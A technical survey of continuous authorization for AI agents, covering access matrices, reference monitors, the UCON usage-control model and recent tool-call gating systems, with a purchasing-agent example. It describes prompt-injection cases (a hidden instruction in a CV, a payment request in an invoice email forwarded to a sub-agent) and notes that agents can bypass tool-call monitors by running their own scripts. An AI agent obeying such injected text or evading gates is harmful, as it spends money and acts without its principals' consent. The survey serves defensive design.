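# Continuous authorization for autonomous AI agents

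## How access control works and what changes when the user is an AI agent

Access control is the branch of computer security that governs what each person or program may do with files, services and devices. Most systems grant a user a set of permissions at login, and those permissions last until the session ends or an administrator withdraws them. Continuous authorization repeats the decision to grant access while the work goes on. Researchers developed the idea in the early 2000s for e-books, medical records and online business. It has a new use now that companies give tasks to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by choosing and making tool calls over many steps. A tool call is a request to outside software, such as a request to send an email or make a payment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on authorization for agents, starting from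 a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026).

### The access matrix and the reference monitor

The basic model is a table. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave every acting party a row and every protected thing a column, and wrote in each cell what the one may do to the other. In the terms now usual, the party is the subject, the thing is the object, and the entry is a right, such as "read" or "pay". A permission joins the three. For the purchasing department of a small company, part of the matrix might look like this:

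| Subject | Supplier register | Invoices | Bank account | Bids from suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing clerk | read | read | pay | none |
| Purchasing manager | read, change | read, change | pay | read |
| Auditor | read | read | read | read |

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems store it in pieces. They can keep each row with its subject, as a list of capabilities (unforgeable tokens that each name an object and the rights over it). Or they can keep each column with its object, as an access control list of who may do what. The matrix also changes over time, so its current entries don't determine who may hold a right later. In Lampson's scheme, the owner of an object can grant rights over it to others, and the holder of a right can pass it on if it has a "copy flag".

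A table of permissions has no effect unless some component checks requests against it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, called that component a reference monitor. It checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of permitted references. Anderson set three requirements for it. The monitor must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter it can turn off its checks. It must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. The system must also always invoke it, because any program that bypasses the checks becomes part of the security system and must itself meet the other two requirements.

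The report applied these tests to a Honeywell mainframe and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but programs had to call supervisor software for input and output. Most of that software ran with the confinement suspended, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. Even if the supervisor was counted as part of the monitor, it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Penetration exercises against the system had also succeeded. Anderson's adversary was a user with legitimate access who could write and run programs, whereas earlier defenses had been built to stop outsiders from getting in.

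### Roles, attributes and the path of one request

Filling in the matrix cell by cell is laborious, and the entries become outdated. NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) points out that with an access control list, the owner decides who gets access before any request arrives. If nobody removes old entries, users accumulate privileges.

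Role-based access control simplifies administration by giving rights to roles, such as clerk or manager, and assigning people to those roles. It becomes hard to manage when access depends on several facts at once. For example, if staff may open medical records only from certain locations and only after recent privacy training, administrators have to create a role for each combination, and the number of roles grows rapidly.

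Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request by testing attributes, which are recorded facts about the subject, the object or the surroundings. In the guide's example, a rule lets every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients, so nobody has to link individual nurses to individual records. Identity and role are attributes too, which is why Hu and colleagues treat access control lists and roles as, in some ways, special cases of ABAC. When an attribute changes, the next decision can change without anyone rewriting the rules.

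Suppose the clerk asks to pay an invoice for 1,800 euros. An enforcement point in front of the payment service holds the request and refers it to a separate decision point. The decision point selects the rules that apply and identifies the attributes they test, here the clerk's department and the supplier's status. It gets the values from a policy information point, which looks them up in the personnel system and the supplier register. The decision point then evaluates the rules and returns "permit" or "deny", and the enforcement point either forwards the payment or refuses it. Staff write and test the rules beforehand through a fourth component, the policy administration point.

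This division lets a company run one decision point for many services, each behind its own enforcement point. Even when every component works, the decision point can make a wrong decision if the supplier register is out of date, because it will apply the correct rule to outdated facts.

### What an agent does differently

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put it inside a host program that describes the available tools and the arguments each one takes. When the model produces a structured request, such as "pay" with a payee and an amount, the host program carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) insist that the model's tool call is only a proposal, which an independent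 component has to authorize. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to software. A growing share of those tools take actions.

Many tool calls have an effect, which is a lasting change in the world or in a system. The commit is the moment when the effect becomes lasting and no component can still withhold it. A gate is an enforcement point that must allow or block each tool call before the commit. In the formal version in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a gate takes the history of committed effects, the proposed action and any scores from a model that judges content, and returns a decision to allow the action, block it or substitute another.

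Anderson's three requirements also apply to gates, but current systems meet them unevenly. According to *Tether* (2026), many production systems have a second language model review each command before it runs. Such a reviewer seems unlikely to meet the third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to verify, which GCOS III failed at 300,000 instructions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) instead describes a monitor that checks every tool call without using a model to decide. Even this may not meet the requirement that the monitor always be invoked. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where the host program dispatches tool calls covers only the actions that the agent declares. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the script can open a network connection that no tool call mentions.

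In theory, an AI agent fits easily into older access control models. Hu and colleagues already allowed the subject to be a "non-person entity", such as an autonomous service, as long as it acts for a person or organization. But an agent behaves differently from earlier subjects.

An ordinary automated account runs a fixed program against known resources, so an engineer can read the code and list the calls it will make. An agent works out its calls from a goal while it runs, so whoever approves its permissions at the start can't know exactly what it will do. The same is true of a human employee, but companies have long experience of what employees do with a payment account, and can fire those who misuse it.

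An agent can also be manipulated through the text it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) explains that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, which reach the model as one stream of text. A job applicant can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate, and the model may comply. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its privileges tricks it into using them on their behalf. This flaw can be fixed in ordinary programs, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. People fall for fraudulent invoices too, so the difference is one of degree, but an attacker can try different wordings on a model with very little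 effort.

Agents also start other agents. A main agent may hand part of its task to a sub-agent, with a shortened description of the job and often the same credentials. Surapani and colleagues describe how this goes wrong when a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task is read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment, with no way to detect that the request began in a stranger's email.

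The problem is worse because many agents hold standing credentials, which stay valid from one task to the next and tend to be broad. For example, a permission to send email does not specify the recipient or the purpose. An agent can also make many calls in the time a supervisor needs to read one log entry, and reviewing the log afterwards does not reverse a payment the agent has already made.

None of this requires a malicious agent. Surapani and colleagues assume only that models are unreliable. But an agent is still in much the same position as the user Anderson described in 1972. It has legitimate access, it can often run programs of its own, and its instructions may come from an enemy.

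### A purchasing agent and its seven rules

One example is an agent that works for the purchasing department described above. It reads email from suppliers, checks invoices against orders and pays them. It also helps prepare tenders, in which the company invites suppliers to bid for a contract, and it may start sub-agents when invoices pile up. A manager sets the task each morning and can revoke it at any time. The company wants the agent to follow seven rules.

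| Rule | Requirement | Facts that decide whether the agent complies |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Pay only approved suppliers. | The payee and the current supplier register |
| R2 | Pay at most 5,000 euros a day in total. | The amount, and the sum already paid that day |
| R3 | Do nothing after the manager revokes the task. | Whether the manager has revoked it by now |
| R4 | A notice to the finance office eventually follows every payment. | What happens after the payment |
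| R5 | No confidential content goes to outsiders. | The recipient, and what the text reveals |
| R6 | Who receives an invitation to the next tender must not depend on confidential bids. | Whom the agent would have invited if the bids had been different |
| R7 | A sub-agent may pay only invoices that the agent that started it assigned to it. | Which agent started it, and which invoices that agent assigned |

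Ray uses a similar assistant for email and payments. Its rules cap daily transfers to each recipient, whereas R2 limits the total. They also ban sending anything after revocation and emailing personal data to recipients who are not on an approved list. Ray also discusses requiring that a confirmation eventually follow every payment, a rule close to R4.

R1 is ordinary attribute-based access control, and the decision point that handled the clerk's invoice could enforce it unchanged. The rules further down the table depend on facts that are harder to supply. A payment system can keep a running total for R2, but no database records what the agent would have done otherwise. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the surrounding software cannot reliably supply an attribute, such as the purpose of a call or the source of the text behind it, an attribute-based decision will either refuse too much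 or rely on attributes that came from the model it is supposed to govern.

### Why a single check at login fails

No check at login can enforce R2 or R3. For example, an agent might log in at nine o'clock on two Tuesdays, each time with nothing spent and its task in force. On the first Tuesday it then requests three payments of 1,500 euros, 4,500 in all. On the second it requests three payments of 2,000 euros, 6,000 in all. The facts at nine o'clock are the same, so a fixed rule that tests only those facts must give the same answer on both days. If it grants the right to pay, the second Tuesday ends with a miss, an allowed action that breaks the policy. If it refuses, the first Tuesday's payments become false blocks, in which the system stops actions that comply. A better rule at nine o'clock would not help, because the agent has not yet made the requests that distinguish the two days.

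The argument for R3 has the same form, with one Tuesday on which the manager revokes the task at eleven and another on which the manager does not. The manager can delete "pay" from the agent's row of the matrix, but the deletion has no effect if no component reads that row after nine. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, describe this as the usual arrangement. A right in the access matrix allows repeated access until someone revokes it, and classic systems check only before access begins.

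The company could load 5,000 euros onto a prepaid card at login and give the agent no other way to pay. This would work for R2 because the card issuer would take over the repeated check, comparing each payment with the remaining balance and then reducing the balance. A credential that expires after an hour is a weaker remedy for R3, because if the manager revokes the task just after the credential is issued, the agent can keep paying for most of an hour.

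Checking every payment at a gate solves R3, provided that the gate reads the task's current state and not a copy from the morning. R2 also requires a recorded total, because a gate that only compared each amount with 5,000 would let all three payments of 2,000 euros through. Each payment must add to this total, and the next decision must test it. Park and Sandhu's usage control model provides for both repeated decisions and attributes that change with use, such as this total.

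In theory, repeating the checks makes two of the rules workable again. How far this can constrain a deployed agent in the middle of a task depends on which of the seven rules a gate can enforce at all, whether anyone can compute in advance what a policy will let an agent reach, how long the checks take, and what a capable agent can still do in pursuit of a goal when all its tool calls pass.

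## The usage control model and its decisions during use

Park and Sandhu designed the UCON model to cover company records and online shops in one framework. A shop might sell the right to play a music file five times. The rights languages of the time could state that limit, but each application had to do the counting itself. In the access matrix, a clerk's right to pay exists whether or not the clerk is paying anything. A UCON system instead determines whether a right exists when the subject attempts access, using the facts at that moment. Nobody can therefore look up what an agent may do later in a table. They would have to determine whether the agent could ever obtain a given permission through any sequence of requests, which is known as the safety problem, and no algorithm can solve it for every policy the model can express.

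### Components and decision factors

UCON has eight components. Subjects, objects and rights are familiar from the access matrix, and subject and object attributes are familiar from attribute-based access control. The other three are authorizations, obligations and conditions, which Park and Sandhu call the decision factors because they are the tests a request has to pass.

An authorization tests the attributes of the subject and the object against the requested right. R1, which limits the purchasing agent to approved suppliers, is an authorization. An obligation is an action that someone, not necessarily the one who wants access, has to perform before or during the use. For example, a surgeon may operate only after the patient has agreed to a consent form. Similarly, the company could require a manager to confirm a supplier's new bank details before the agent pays into the new account. A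 condition tests the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack.

The boundaries between these factors are loose. Park and Sandhu show three ways to write a rule that a junior doctor may operate only when a senior doctor is present. It can be a condition on the current time and the duty hours, an obligation on a senior doctor to agree to be available, or an authorization that checks a list of on-duty seniors stored among the junior doctor's attributes. The choice matters in practice because authorizations and obligations can come with changes to attributes, while conditions cannot.

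"Obligation" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. R4 requires a notice to the finance office after every payment, but by then the system has already decided whether to allow the payment. Park and Sandhu call such duties global obligations and leave them out of the core model, because missing one can affect only later requests.

### Continuity and mutability

UCON adds continuity, meaning that the system can test the decision factors during use as well as before it. It also adds mutability, meaning that use itself can change attributes.

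In this literature, an "immutable" attribute can change, but only when an administrator changes it. The purchasing agent's task status is immutable in this sense because the manager changes it by revoking the task, and the agent's actions in the payment system don't affect it. The sum already paid today is mutable because every payment raises it.

Park, Zhang and Sandhu's *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control* further divides mutable attributes into temporary and persistent ones. A temporary attribute, such as the last time a user was active on a connection, exists for a single use, while a persistent attribute survives from one use to the next. For R2, the daily total has to be persistent, because otherwise the agent could get another 5,000 euros by ending its session and opening a new one.

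Combining the decision factors, the time of the decision and the time of any update gives the family of core models:

| | 0: no update | 1: update before use | 2: update during use | 3: update after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preA | yes | yes | no | yes |
| onA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| preB | yes | yes | no | yes |
| onB | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| preC | yes | no | no | no |
| onC | yes | no | no | no |

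In a model name such as preA0, the capital letter gives the decision factor (A for authorizations, B for obligations, C for conditions). The prefix shows whether the system checks that factor before the use ("pre") or during it ("on"), and the number shows when attributes change. In preA0, the system checks the authorization once and updates no attributes, which covers most traditional access control. A prepaid account is preA1, because the system checks the balance and reduces it before the use starts. In onA2, the system keeps checking the authorization and updating attributes during the use.

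The "yes" entries add up to 16 models. Park and Sandhu consider one use at a time and rule out preA2 and preB2 because an update during the use cannot affect a decision already made, so it might as well wait until the use ends. *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control* (Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, 2005) restores both models, noting that an update during one use may affect other uses by the same subject or of the same object. Real systems usually combine several core models.

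### The rule for stopping

For a check before access, preA0, Park and Sandhu write:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Here s is the subject, o is the object, r is the right, and ATT stands for the attributes of each. The system allows the access only if the test preA is true. The arrow means that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, so a company can add rules, and a request has to satisfy all of them.

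In ongoing authorization without updates, onA0, any access may start without a test. A single rule governs when the system ends it:

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

The system stops the access whenever the test onA is false (¬ means "not"). The arrow now points the other way, so a failed test is enough to stop the access.

One of Park and Sandhu's examples is an object that ten people may use at once. When an eleventh person requests access, the system lets that person in and ends the access of whoever started earliest. No check at the start could produce this result, because the person who loses access met every requirement when they began and did nothing to cause the loss.

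A failed pre-authorization prevents the use from starting, while a failed ongoing authorization stops a use already under way and prevents only what would have come next. Most policies therefore need both kinds of check. Park and Sandhu point out that checking a user's certificate for revocation during a session makes little sense unless the system also examined the certificate at the start.

In principle the test has to hold throughout the use, but Park and Sandhu expect real systems to run it at intervals or when some event occurs, so a revocation will take effect after some delay. They leave the decision about when to run the test to whoever builds the system.

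### A session as a state machine

Park and Sandhu gave definitions but did not specify the order of events. Zhang and colleagues specified it using an extended form of the temporal logic of actions, Leslie Lamport's notation for describing how systems change state. They treat each use as a session that is always in one of six states.

A session begins in the state "initial" and moves to "requesting" when the subject asks for access. The system then either denies the request, which moves the session to "denied", or permits it, which moves the session to "accessing". From "accessing", the session moves either to "end" when the subject finishes or to "revoked" when the system withdraws the permission. The subject controls only the request and the voluntary ending, and the system performs every other step, including all attribute updates.

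In this notation, the rule for a check before access becomes:

permitaccess(s, o, r) → ◆(tryaccess(s, o, r) ∧ p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ)

The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier point in this session", ∧ means "and", and the p's are the tests. If the system permits access, then the tests were all true when the subject made the request. The rule for ongoing authorization is:

□(¬(p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ) ∧ state(s, o, r) = accessing → revokeaccess(s, o, r))

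The symbol □ means "always". Whenever any test is false while the session is in "accessing", the system revokes the access.

The first formula requires the tests to be true at the time of the request, so they may be false by the time the system grants it. Zhang and colleagues considered stricter versions, including one in which the tests must stay true until the request is granted. They chose the loosest version because an update before use can make a test false. For example, a customer with 10 euros of credit has enough to buy a 10-euro book, but no longer does after the system deducts the price.

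Updates can occur at several points:

- Between the request and the permission, the system can make a pre-update, such as deducting a price. It can also update an attribute after a denial, so the company could keep a count of the agent's refused payments.
- While the session is in "accessing", the system can make ongoing updates, once or repeatedly.
- After "end" or "revoked", the system can make a post-update, and the two cases can differ. A normal ending might add to the user's total time, while a revocation might record when and why it happened, for a later audit.

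Park, Zhang and Sandhu's example of a prepaid phone card uses all three kinds of update. The card holds 10 euros and a call costs 50 cents a minute. Before the call, the system divides the balance by the price and stores an allowance of 20 minutes. During the call, it adds each minute to the minutes used and stops the call when they exceed the allowance. Afterwards, it subtracts the cost from the balance. If the system counts whole minutes and applies this rule literally, it stops the call at minute 21 and charges 10.50 euros, which is 50 cents more than the card held. An ongoing check on a running total can overshoot by one step because it counts only what the user has already consumed. A spending limit for an agent should add the requested amount to the total before comparing it with the limit.

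Zhang and colleagues also showed that eight templates, two for decisions and six for updates, are enough to write any UCON policy. They proved that if a policy uses each template at most once, at least one possible system satisfies all its rules. These results are modest, because the first follows almost directly from how they built the templates, and neither shows that a given policy achieves what its author wanted.

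### One morning of the purchasing agent

The purchasing agent's first three rules each fit a different core model. R1 is preA0, because it tests the supplier's status and changes nothing. R2 is preA1, because it tests a total and then raises it. R3 needs onA0, because the manager may revoke the task at any time.

One way to write them is to treat the agent's whole working session as one long use of the payment account, and each payment as a short use of one invoice. For the session, the company writes R3 as a check at the start and a check throughout:

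allowed(agent, account, operate) ⇒ task(agent) = active

stopped(agent, account, operate) ⇐ task(agent) ≠ active

For each payment, R1 and R2 become:

allowed(agent, invoice, pay) ⇒ supplier_status(invoice) = approved

allowed(agent, invoice, pay) ⇒ spent(agent) + amount(invoice) ≤ 5,000

preUpdate: spent(agent) = spent(agent) + amount(invoice)

One more rule must connect the two levels by requiring a session in the state "accessing" for any payment. Zhang and colleagues treat a session's state as a system attribute, so this rule is a condition in their terms.

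Suppose the agent starts at nine having spent nothing, all its invoices come from approved suppliers, and the manager revokes the task at eleven.

| Event | Test | Result | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a session | The task is active | Permitted | 0 |
| It requests a payment of 3,000 | 0 + 3,000 = 3,000 | Permitted | 3,000 |
| It requests a payment of 1,500 | 3,000 + 1,500 = 4,500 | Permitted | 4,500 |
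| It requests a payment of 800 | 4,500 + 800 = 5,300 | Denied | 4,500 |
| The manager revokes the task | The task is no longer active | Session revoked | 4,500 |
| It requests a payment of 400 | No session is open | Denied | 4,500 |

Denying the 800-euro payment ends only that request. The total stays at 4,500 euros and the session stays open, so the agent could still have paid an invoice of up to 500 euros before eleven. The 400-euro payment would have been within the limit, and the gate denies it only because of the revocation. If the purchasing department had removed a supplier from the register at ten, the next invoice from that supplier would have failed R1 in the same way, without anyone changing the agent's session.

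If the agent only made payments, the company would not need the ongoing rule, because it could check the task's status before each payment. The rule is needed when a single use lasts a long time, such as downloading a large archive or running an hour-long script. A check applied only to new requests would let these continue after eleven.

Zhang and colleagues assume that every action takes effect instantly, but they acknowledge that real updates can be late or fail. If the bank rejects the payment of 1,500 euros after the gate's pre-update has added it to the total, the total will be too high and cause false blocks for the rest of the day, unless a recovery step subtracts the payment. The daily total also has to return to zero at midnight, and no payment triggers that reset. Developers can handle this by storing the date of the last payment next to the total.

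### Extending the XACML standard

Most of the working systems grew out of XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), a standard from the industry consortium OASIS for writing attribute-based policies. When Park and Sandhu published their model, they noted that XACML covered neither mutable attributes nor ongoing decisions. A decision point evaluated each request once and did not reassess it afterward.

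Continuous control requires more machinery. The decision point has to track which sessions are open and which attributes each one depends on. Some component has to monitor those attributes and trigger a new evaluation when one changes. The enforcement point also has to accept an unrequested "stop" message long after the original "permit".

Lazouski (2011), in *Access and Usage Control in Grid*, built such a system for grid computing, in which organizations lend each other computers over the internet. A grid job can run for hours or days, so a permission checked at submission may be out of date long before the job finishes. Lazouski used coarse-grained policies to govern who may use a grid service and fine-grained policies to monitor what a running job does with the underlying computer. An agent's scripts need the same fine-grained monitoring, because a gate on tool calls cannot follow what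 they do. Lazouski also added a risk-based method for approximating continuous control, because the monitor cannot always get fresh values of attributes that change.

*A Prototype for Enforcing Usage Control Policies Based on XACML*, by Lazouski, Martinelli and Mori, describes an architecture and a working prototype for U-XACML, their extension of the XACML standard. Hariri (2024) writes in *Extensible Model and Policy Engine for Usage Control and Policy-Based Governance* that the policy language covers the phases before, during and after use, and that the system still fully supports ordinary attribute-based access control. A company could therefore keep its existing rules and add ongoing ones where it needs them. Lazouski and other researchers later used the framework to interrupt the use of cloud servers, smart-home devices and files already copied to Android phones.

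Distributed systems must also keep attributes consistent across locations. Zhang (2008) tested a prototype that passes attribute values back and forth between a central repository and several decision points. *Architecture, Workflows, and Prototype for Stateful Data Usage Control in Cloud*, by Lazouski, Mancini and colleagues, deals with copies of the same data in different places, and its policies also specify which parties must take part in each decision.

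Casbin's *Usage Control (UCON)* documents an add-on that brings usage control to Casbin, an open-source authorization library. The add-on marks a session as stopped and records the reason, but the developer has to write the code that closes connections or cleans up. In the sample program, that code checks the session's status every 200 milliseconds. Without that code, the agent can keep working after its session is marked as stopped.

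### What the model left open

Zhang and colleagues state that their formulas do not capture interactions between sessions that run at the same time. Suppose the purchasing agent has spent 3,000 euros, and two of its sub-agents, drawing on the same total, each request a payment of 1,500 at the same moment. Both requests meet R2, because 3,000 plus 1,500 is 4,500. The system permits both and then raises the total twice, to 6,000. Each session satisfies the formulas, but their combined spending breaks the limit. Casbin's documentation advises developers to make attribute updates atomic, meaning that no other operation can come in between. For R2, the atomic step has to include both the test and the addition, so that the second request is tested against the updated total of 4,500.

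Park and Sandhu also left out administration, meaning who may set the rules and the immutable attributes. R1 offers little protection if the agent can edit the supplier register. They did not specify how a system obtains current attribute values from a trusted source. They considered this problem important but left it to implementers.

UCON+, a later extension, addresses some of these gaps. Hariri objects that existing UCON systems trust the sources of their attributes, even when the values come from outside organizations. UCON+ adds policies that govern the attributes and can check or set a value before and after the main policy uses it. For the purchasing agent, such a policy might reject a change to a supplier's status unless it came from the purchasing department.

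Hariri's other main objection is to UCON's fixed sequence of before, during and after. UCON can end a session but can't suspend one. UCON+ lets the designer define a session's states and the rules for moving between them, as a finite automaton. A company could add a "suspended" state, in which the purchasing agent waits while the manager looks into a strange invoice, then resumes the same session. In a system for cars, Hariri uses this flexibility to take safety measures before the system withdraws a permission, since cutting off a driver's access at full speed would be dangerous. An agent halfway through a set of linked database changes might need similar measures before it loses access.

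This flexibility makes it harder to define exactly what a correct system should do. In *Specifying a Usage Control System*, Schöpp, Xu and colleagues (2023) considered the XACML standard a sufficient specification for attribute-based policies, but found continuous control, obligations and concurrency much harder to specify. They wrote a specification of UCON+ in Answer Set Programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds every outcome consistent with a set of rules.

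Delegation is the gap that matters most for R7, under which a sub-agent may pay only the invoices assigned to it. Park and Sandhu sketched a chain in which whoever passes on an object controls how the next person uses it, within limits set earlier in the chain, but they excluded rights of delegation from the core model. A later system, described by Hariri, partly fills this gap. It controls access to large datasets and arranges sessions in a tree, so that if permission to use a program leads to permission to read a database, the second session becomes a child of the first. When the system revokes a session, it also revokes everything below it. In a tree like this, the manager's revocation at eleven would stop the purchasing agent and all its sub-agents together. R7 would still need a record of which invoices each sub-agent had been assigned, which the tree does not provide.

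## Applying ongoing authorization to an agent's task

UCON's ongoing rules rely on an access lasting long enough for the facts to change. A phone call or a grid job lasts that long, but most tool calls do not. The purchasing agent's payment request, for example, may take a second. If a developer treats each call as a complete UCON session, the session is in the "accessing" state only briefly, so an ongoing rule has little opportunity to stop it. The agent's credentials and task last much longer than a single call. To apply the model, the developer has to decide what counts as the session, who counts as the subject, and which attributes carry over from one call to the next.

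### The session, the subject and the state between calls

Treating each call as a session is the simplest option. The gate makes a new decision for each payment, and R1, R2 and R3 all work as long as it reads current facts. But a rule such as "compare the invoice with the order before paying it" involves two calls, so some component has to keep a record of the first call after its session closes.

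Another option is to treat a credential's lifetime as the session, since many systems can already issue, time and revoke credentials. But a credential rarely lasts exactly as long as the reason for granting it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) cites an example from the security organization OWASP. A purchasing agent obtains authorization for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent completes the purchase with its earlier token. The token has become a stale permission, one still in use after the facts that justified it have changed.

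The session can also be the whole task, as in the UCON rules for the purchasing agent, which had one long use of the payment account and a short use for each invoice. This suits R3, because the manager revokes the task rather than a particular call. However, every call must carry the task's identity, including calls by sub-agents and payments waiting in a queue. Someone must also define when the task ends, which is easy for "pay these twelve invoices" but hard for "deal with the inbox".

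The choice of subject is just as open. Surapani and colleagues describe five layers of authority: the human user, the operator that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools they call. A user may request something the operator forbids, or may have no right to use a tool the operator offers. If the gate treats the manager as the subject, the purchasing agent inherits the manager's right to change the supplier register. If it treats each sub-agent as a separate subject, it can enforce R7, but three sub-agents, each with its own daily total, could together spend 15,000 euros under R2. A workable gate probably has to record the whole chain from manager to sub-agent with every call and apply each rule to the relevant part. It would then check R2 against one shared total and R7 against the sub-agent's own list of invoices.

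Surapani and colleagues want the chain of delegation to be accompanied by a second record of where the content that prompted a call came from. In their invoice example, this record would have shown that the payment request came from a stranger's email.

Attributes also have to last for different lengths of time. The daily total has to carry over from one task to the next, while the manager's approval of an unusual payment should normally expire when the task ends.

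*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real rules need such records. It found 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. An enforcement system could decide 29% of them from a single operation, such as one command or file access. Another 16% needed a record of earlier operations, as in "run the tests before committing". The rest depended on the contents of files or concerned only the agent's reasoning and style. Most projects (81%) had at least one rule that needed a record, and 95% of these rules also left something for the reader to work out from the project or the task, such as which command runs the tests.

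### Authority that depends on current evidence

The attributes so far describe the agent's request and its past actions. Shajari's framework, assurance-conditioned continuous authorization (ACCA), adds the reasons for trusting the agent. If a company tested an agent under certain conditions and those conditions change, the agent's authority can change too, even if the rules and the agent stay the same.

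In the framework, the agent's principal (the person or organization it acts for) first declares a ceiling, which is the most the agent may do. Later steps can only allocate authority within that ceiling, and raising it requires a separate decision by the principal or another authorized process.

Next comes the evidence, such as test results, security checks and reports from monitoring software. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if it passes two tests:

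χₑ(t) = Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, including the model version, the agent's memory, its tools and outside conditions. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired, and applicable if the conditions it comes from still hold. For example, an evaluation of version 17 of the agent's software is still authentic after an upgrade to version 18, but it may no longer reflect how the agent behaves.

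The evidence that passes both tests supports claims, for example that a trading strategy is safe in current markets or that untrusted text is not steering the agent. A policy then turns the claims into the agent's current authority:

A_eff = F(A, Xₜ, E*, C, P), with A_eff ⪯ A

A is the ceiling, E* is the evidence that counts, C is the set of supported claims and P is the policy. The symbol ⪯ means "no more permissive than". Two companies with the same evidence can reach different results. One might bar a less-tested trading model from placing any orders, while the other allows practice trades with human confirmation.

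An agent's authority in this framework includes separate parts such as permitted actions, spending limits, required approvals and the right to delegate. The framework can therefore lower a limit when a piece of evidence is lost, without shutting the agent down, and restore the limit when new evidence arrives. A separate decision point checks each request against the agent's current authority and any conditions specific to that request. It can permit or deny the request, hold it until a condition is met, or escalate it to a person.

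Finally, each state of the agent's authority has a version number, which Shajari calls the authority epoch. The number goes up by one whenever the authority changes in any direction, and stays the same when a re-evaluation changes nothing. Every approved action carries the number that was current when the decision point approved it. The enforcement point compares that number with the present one and rejects the action if they differ.

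In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41 and queued. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version changes to 42. The enforcement point checks the version and refuses the order, which then needs a complete new authorization under version 42. Without this check, a worker that treated everything in the queue as approved would submit the order.

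The same thing could happen to the purchasing agent. Suppose the company tested it with one language model and the vendor replaces that model at noon. The test results no longer apply, so the policy cuts the daily limit from 5,000 euros to 500 until someone repeats the tests. The payments queued for the afternoon now have an old version number.

Some approvals can lapse without changing the agent's general authority. Shajari describes an agent that may place orders of up to $10,000 and has compliance clearance for one order of $8,000. If the compliance office withdraws the clearance, the $10,000 limit remains in place, so the authority version number does not change. ACCA provides an optional second version number for such cases, but the prototype does not implement it.

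The main difficulty with the version check is knowing when to change the number. Someone has to declare which evidence depends on which conditions. If nobody recorded that the tests covered only invoices in English, the number will not change when German invoices arrive. Shajari leaves the problem of finding missing dependencies and unknown changes to future research. The prototype also keeps a single number for all of an agent's authority under one principal, so a lower payment limit forces the agent to seek new authorization even for a queued email that the limit does not affect.

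Shajari tested the framework in one simulated trading domain, with a local gateway in front of a simulated broker. Shajari used scenarios to check that the system refused actions nobody had permitted, reduced and restored authority as evidence changed, ignored irrelevant changes and rejected outdated orders. The results support the claim that the mechanism works as designed in that setting, but they don't show whether evidence about a real agent would reduce its authority at the right moments, an assumption the rest of the framework depends on. Shajari acknowledges that an earlier framework, *Earned Authority*, had a fixed ceiling on authority and required evidence before authority could grow beneath it.

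### Engines that check each call

ACCA leaves the decision on each request to a separate engine. Four recent research systems make this decision in different ways. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the permissions a task needs and applies rules about the context of each call. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues short-lived tokens and checks where the arguments of a call came from. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) keeps the authorization state in a Petri net, a kind of process diagram. ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues built after their study of instruction files, works inside the operating system.

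The first three systems were tested by their developers on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent carries out office, banking and travel tasks while attackers hide instructions in the emails and web pages it reads. The table gives one result for each system, with the undefended agent's figure before the arrow.

| System | Where it stands | What it records | Security result | Task result without attacks |
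|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActGov | Between the agent and its tools | Task permissions, earlier steps, outstanding approvals | AgentDojo with DeepSeek-v4-pro: attack success 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% of tasks completed |
| AgentCap | Between the agent and its tools | Tokens held, calls left, sources of values, a trust score | AgentDojo with GPT-5.4: attack success 33.2% → 0% | 7.2 points fewer tasks completed |
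| ToolFence | Between the agent and its tools | Stage of the task, capabilities, tool outputs, uses left | AgentDojo with Qwen3-max: attack success 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% of tasks completed |
| ActPlane | In the operating-system kernel | Labels on processes, files and connections; order of events | OpenAgentSafety: unsafe outcomes in 106 → 28 of 361 tasks | OctoBench: score for the user's requests up 9.9 points on 21 coding tasks |

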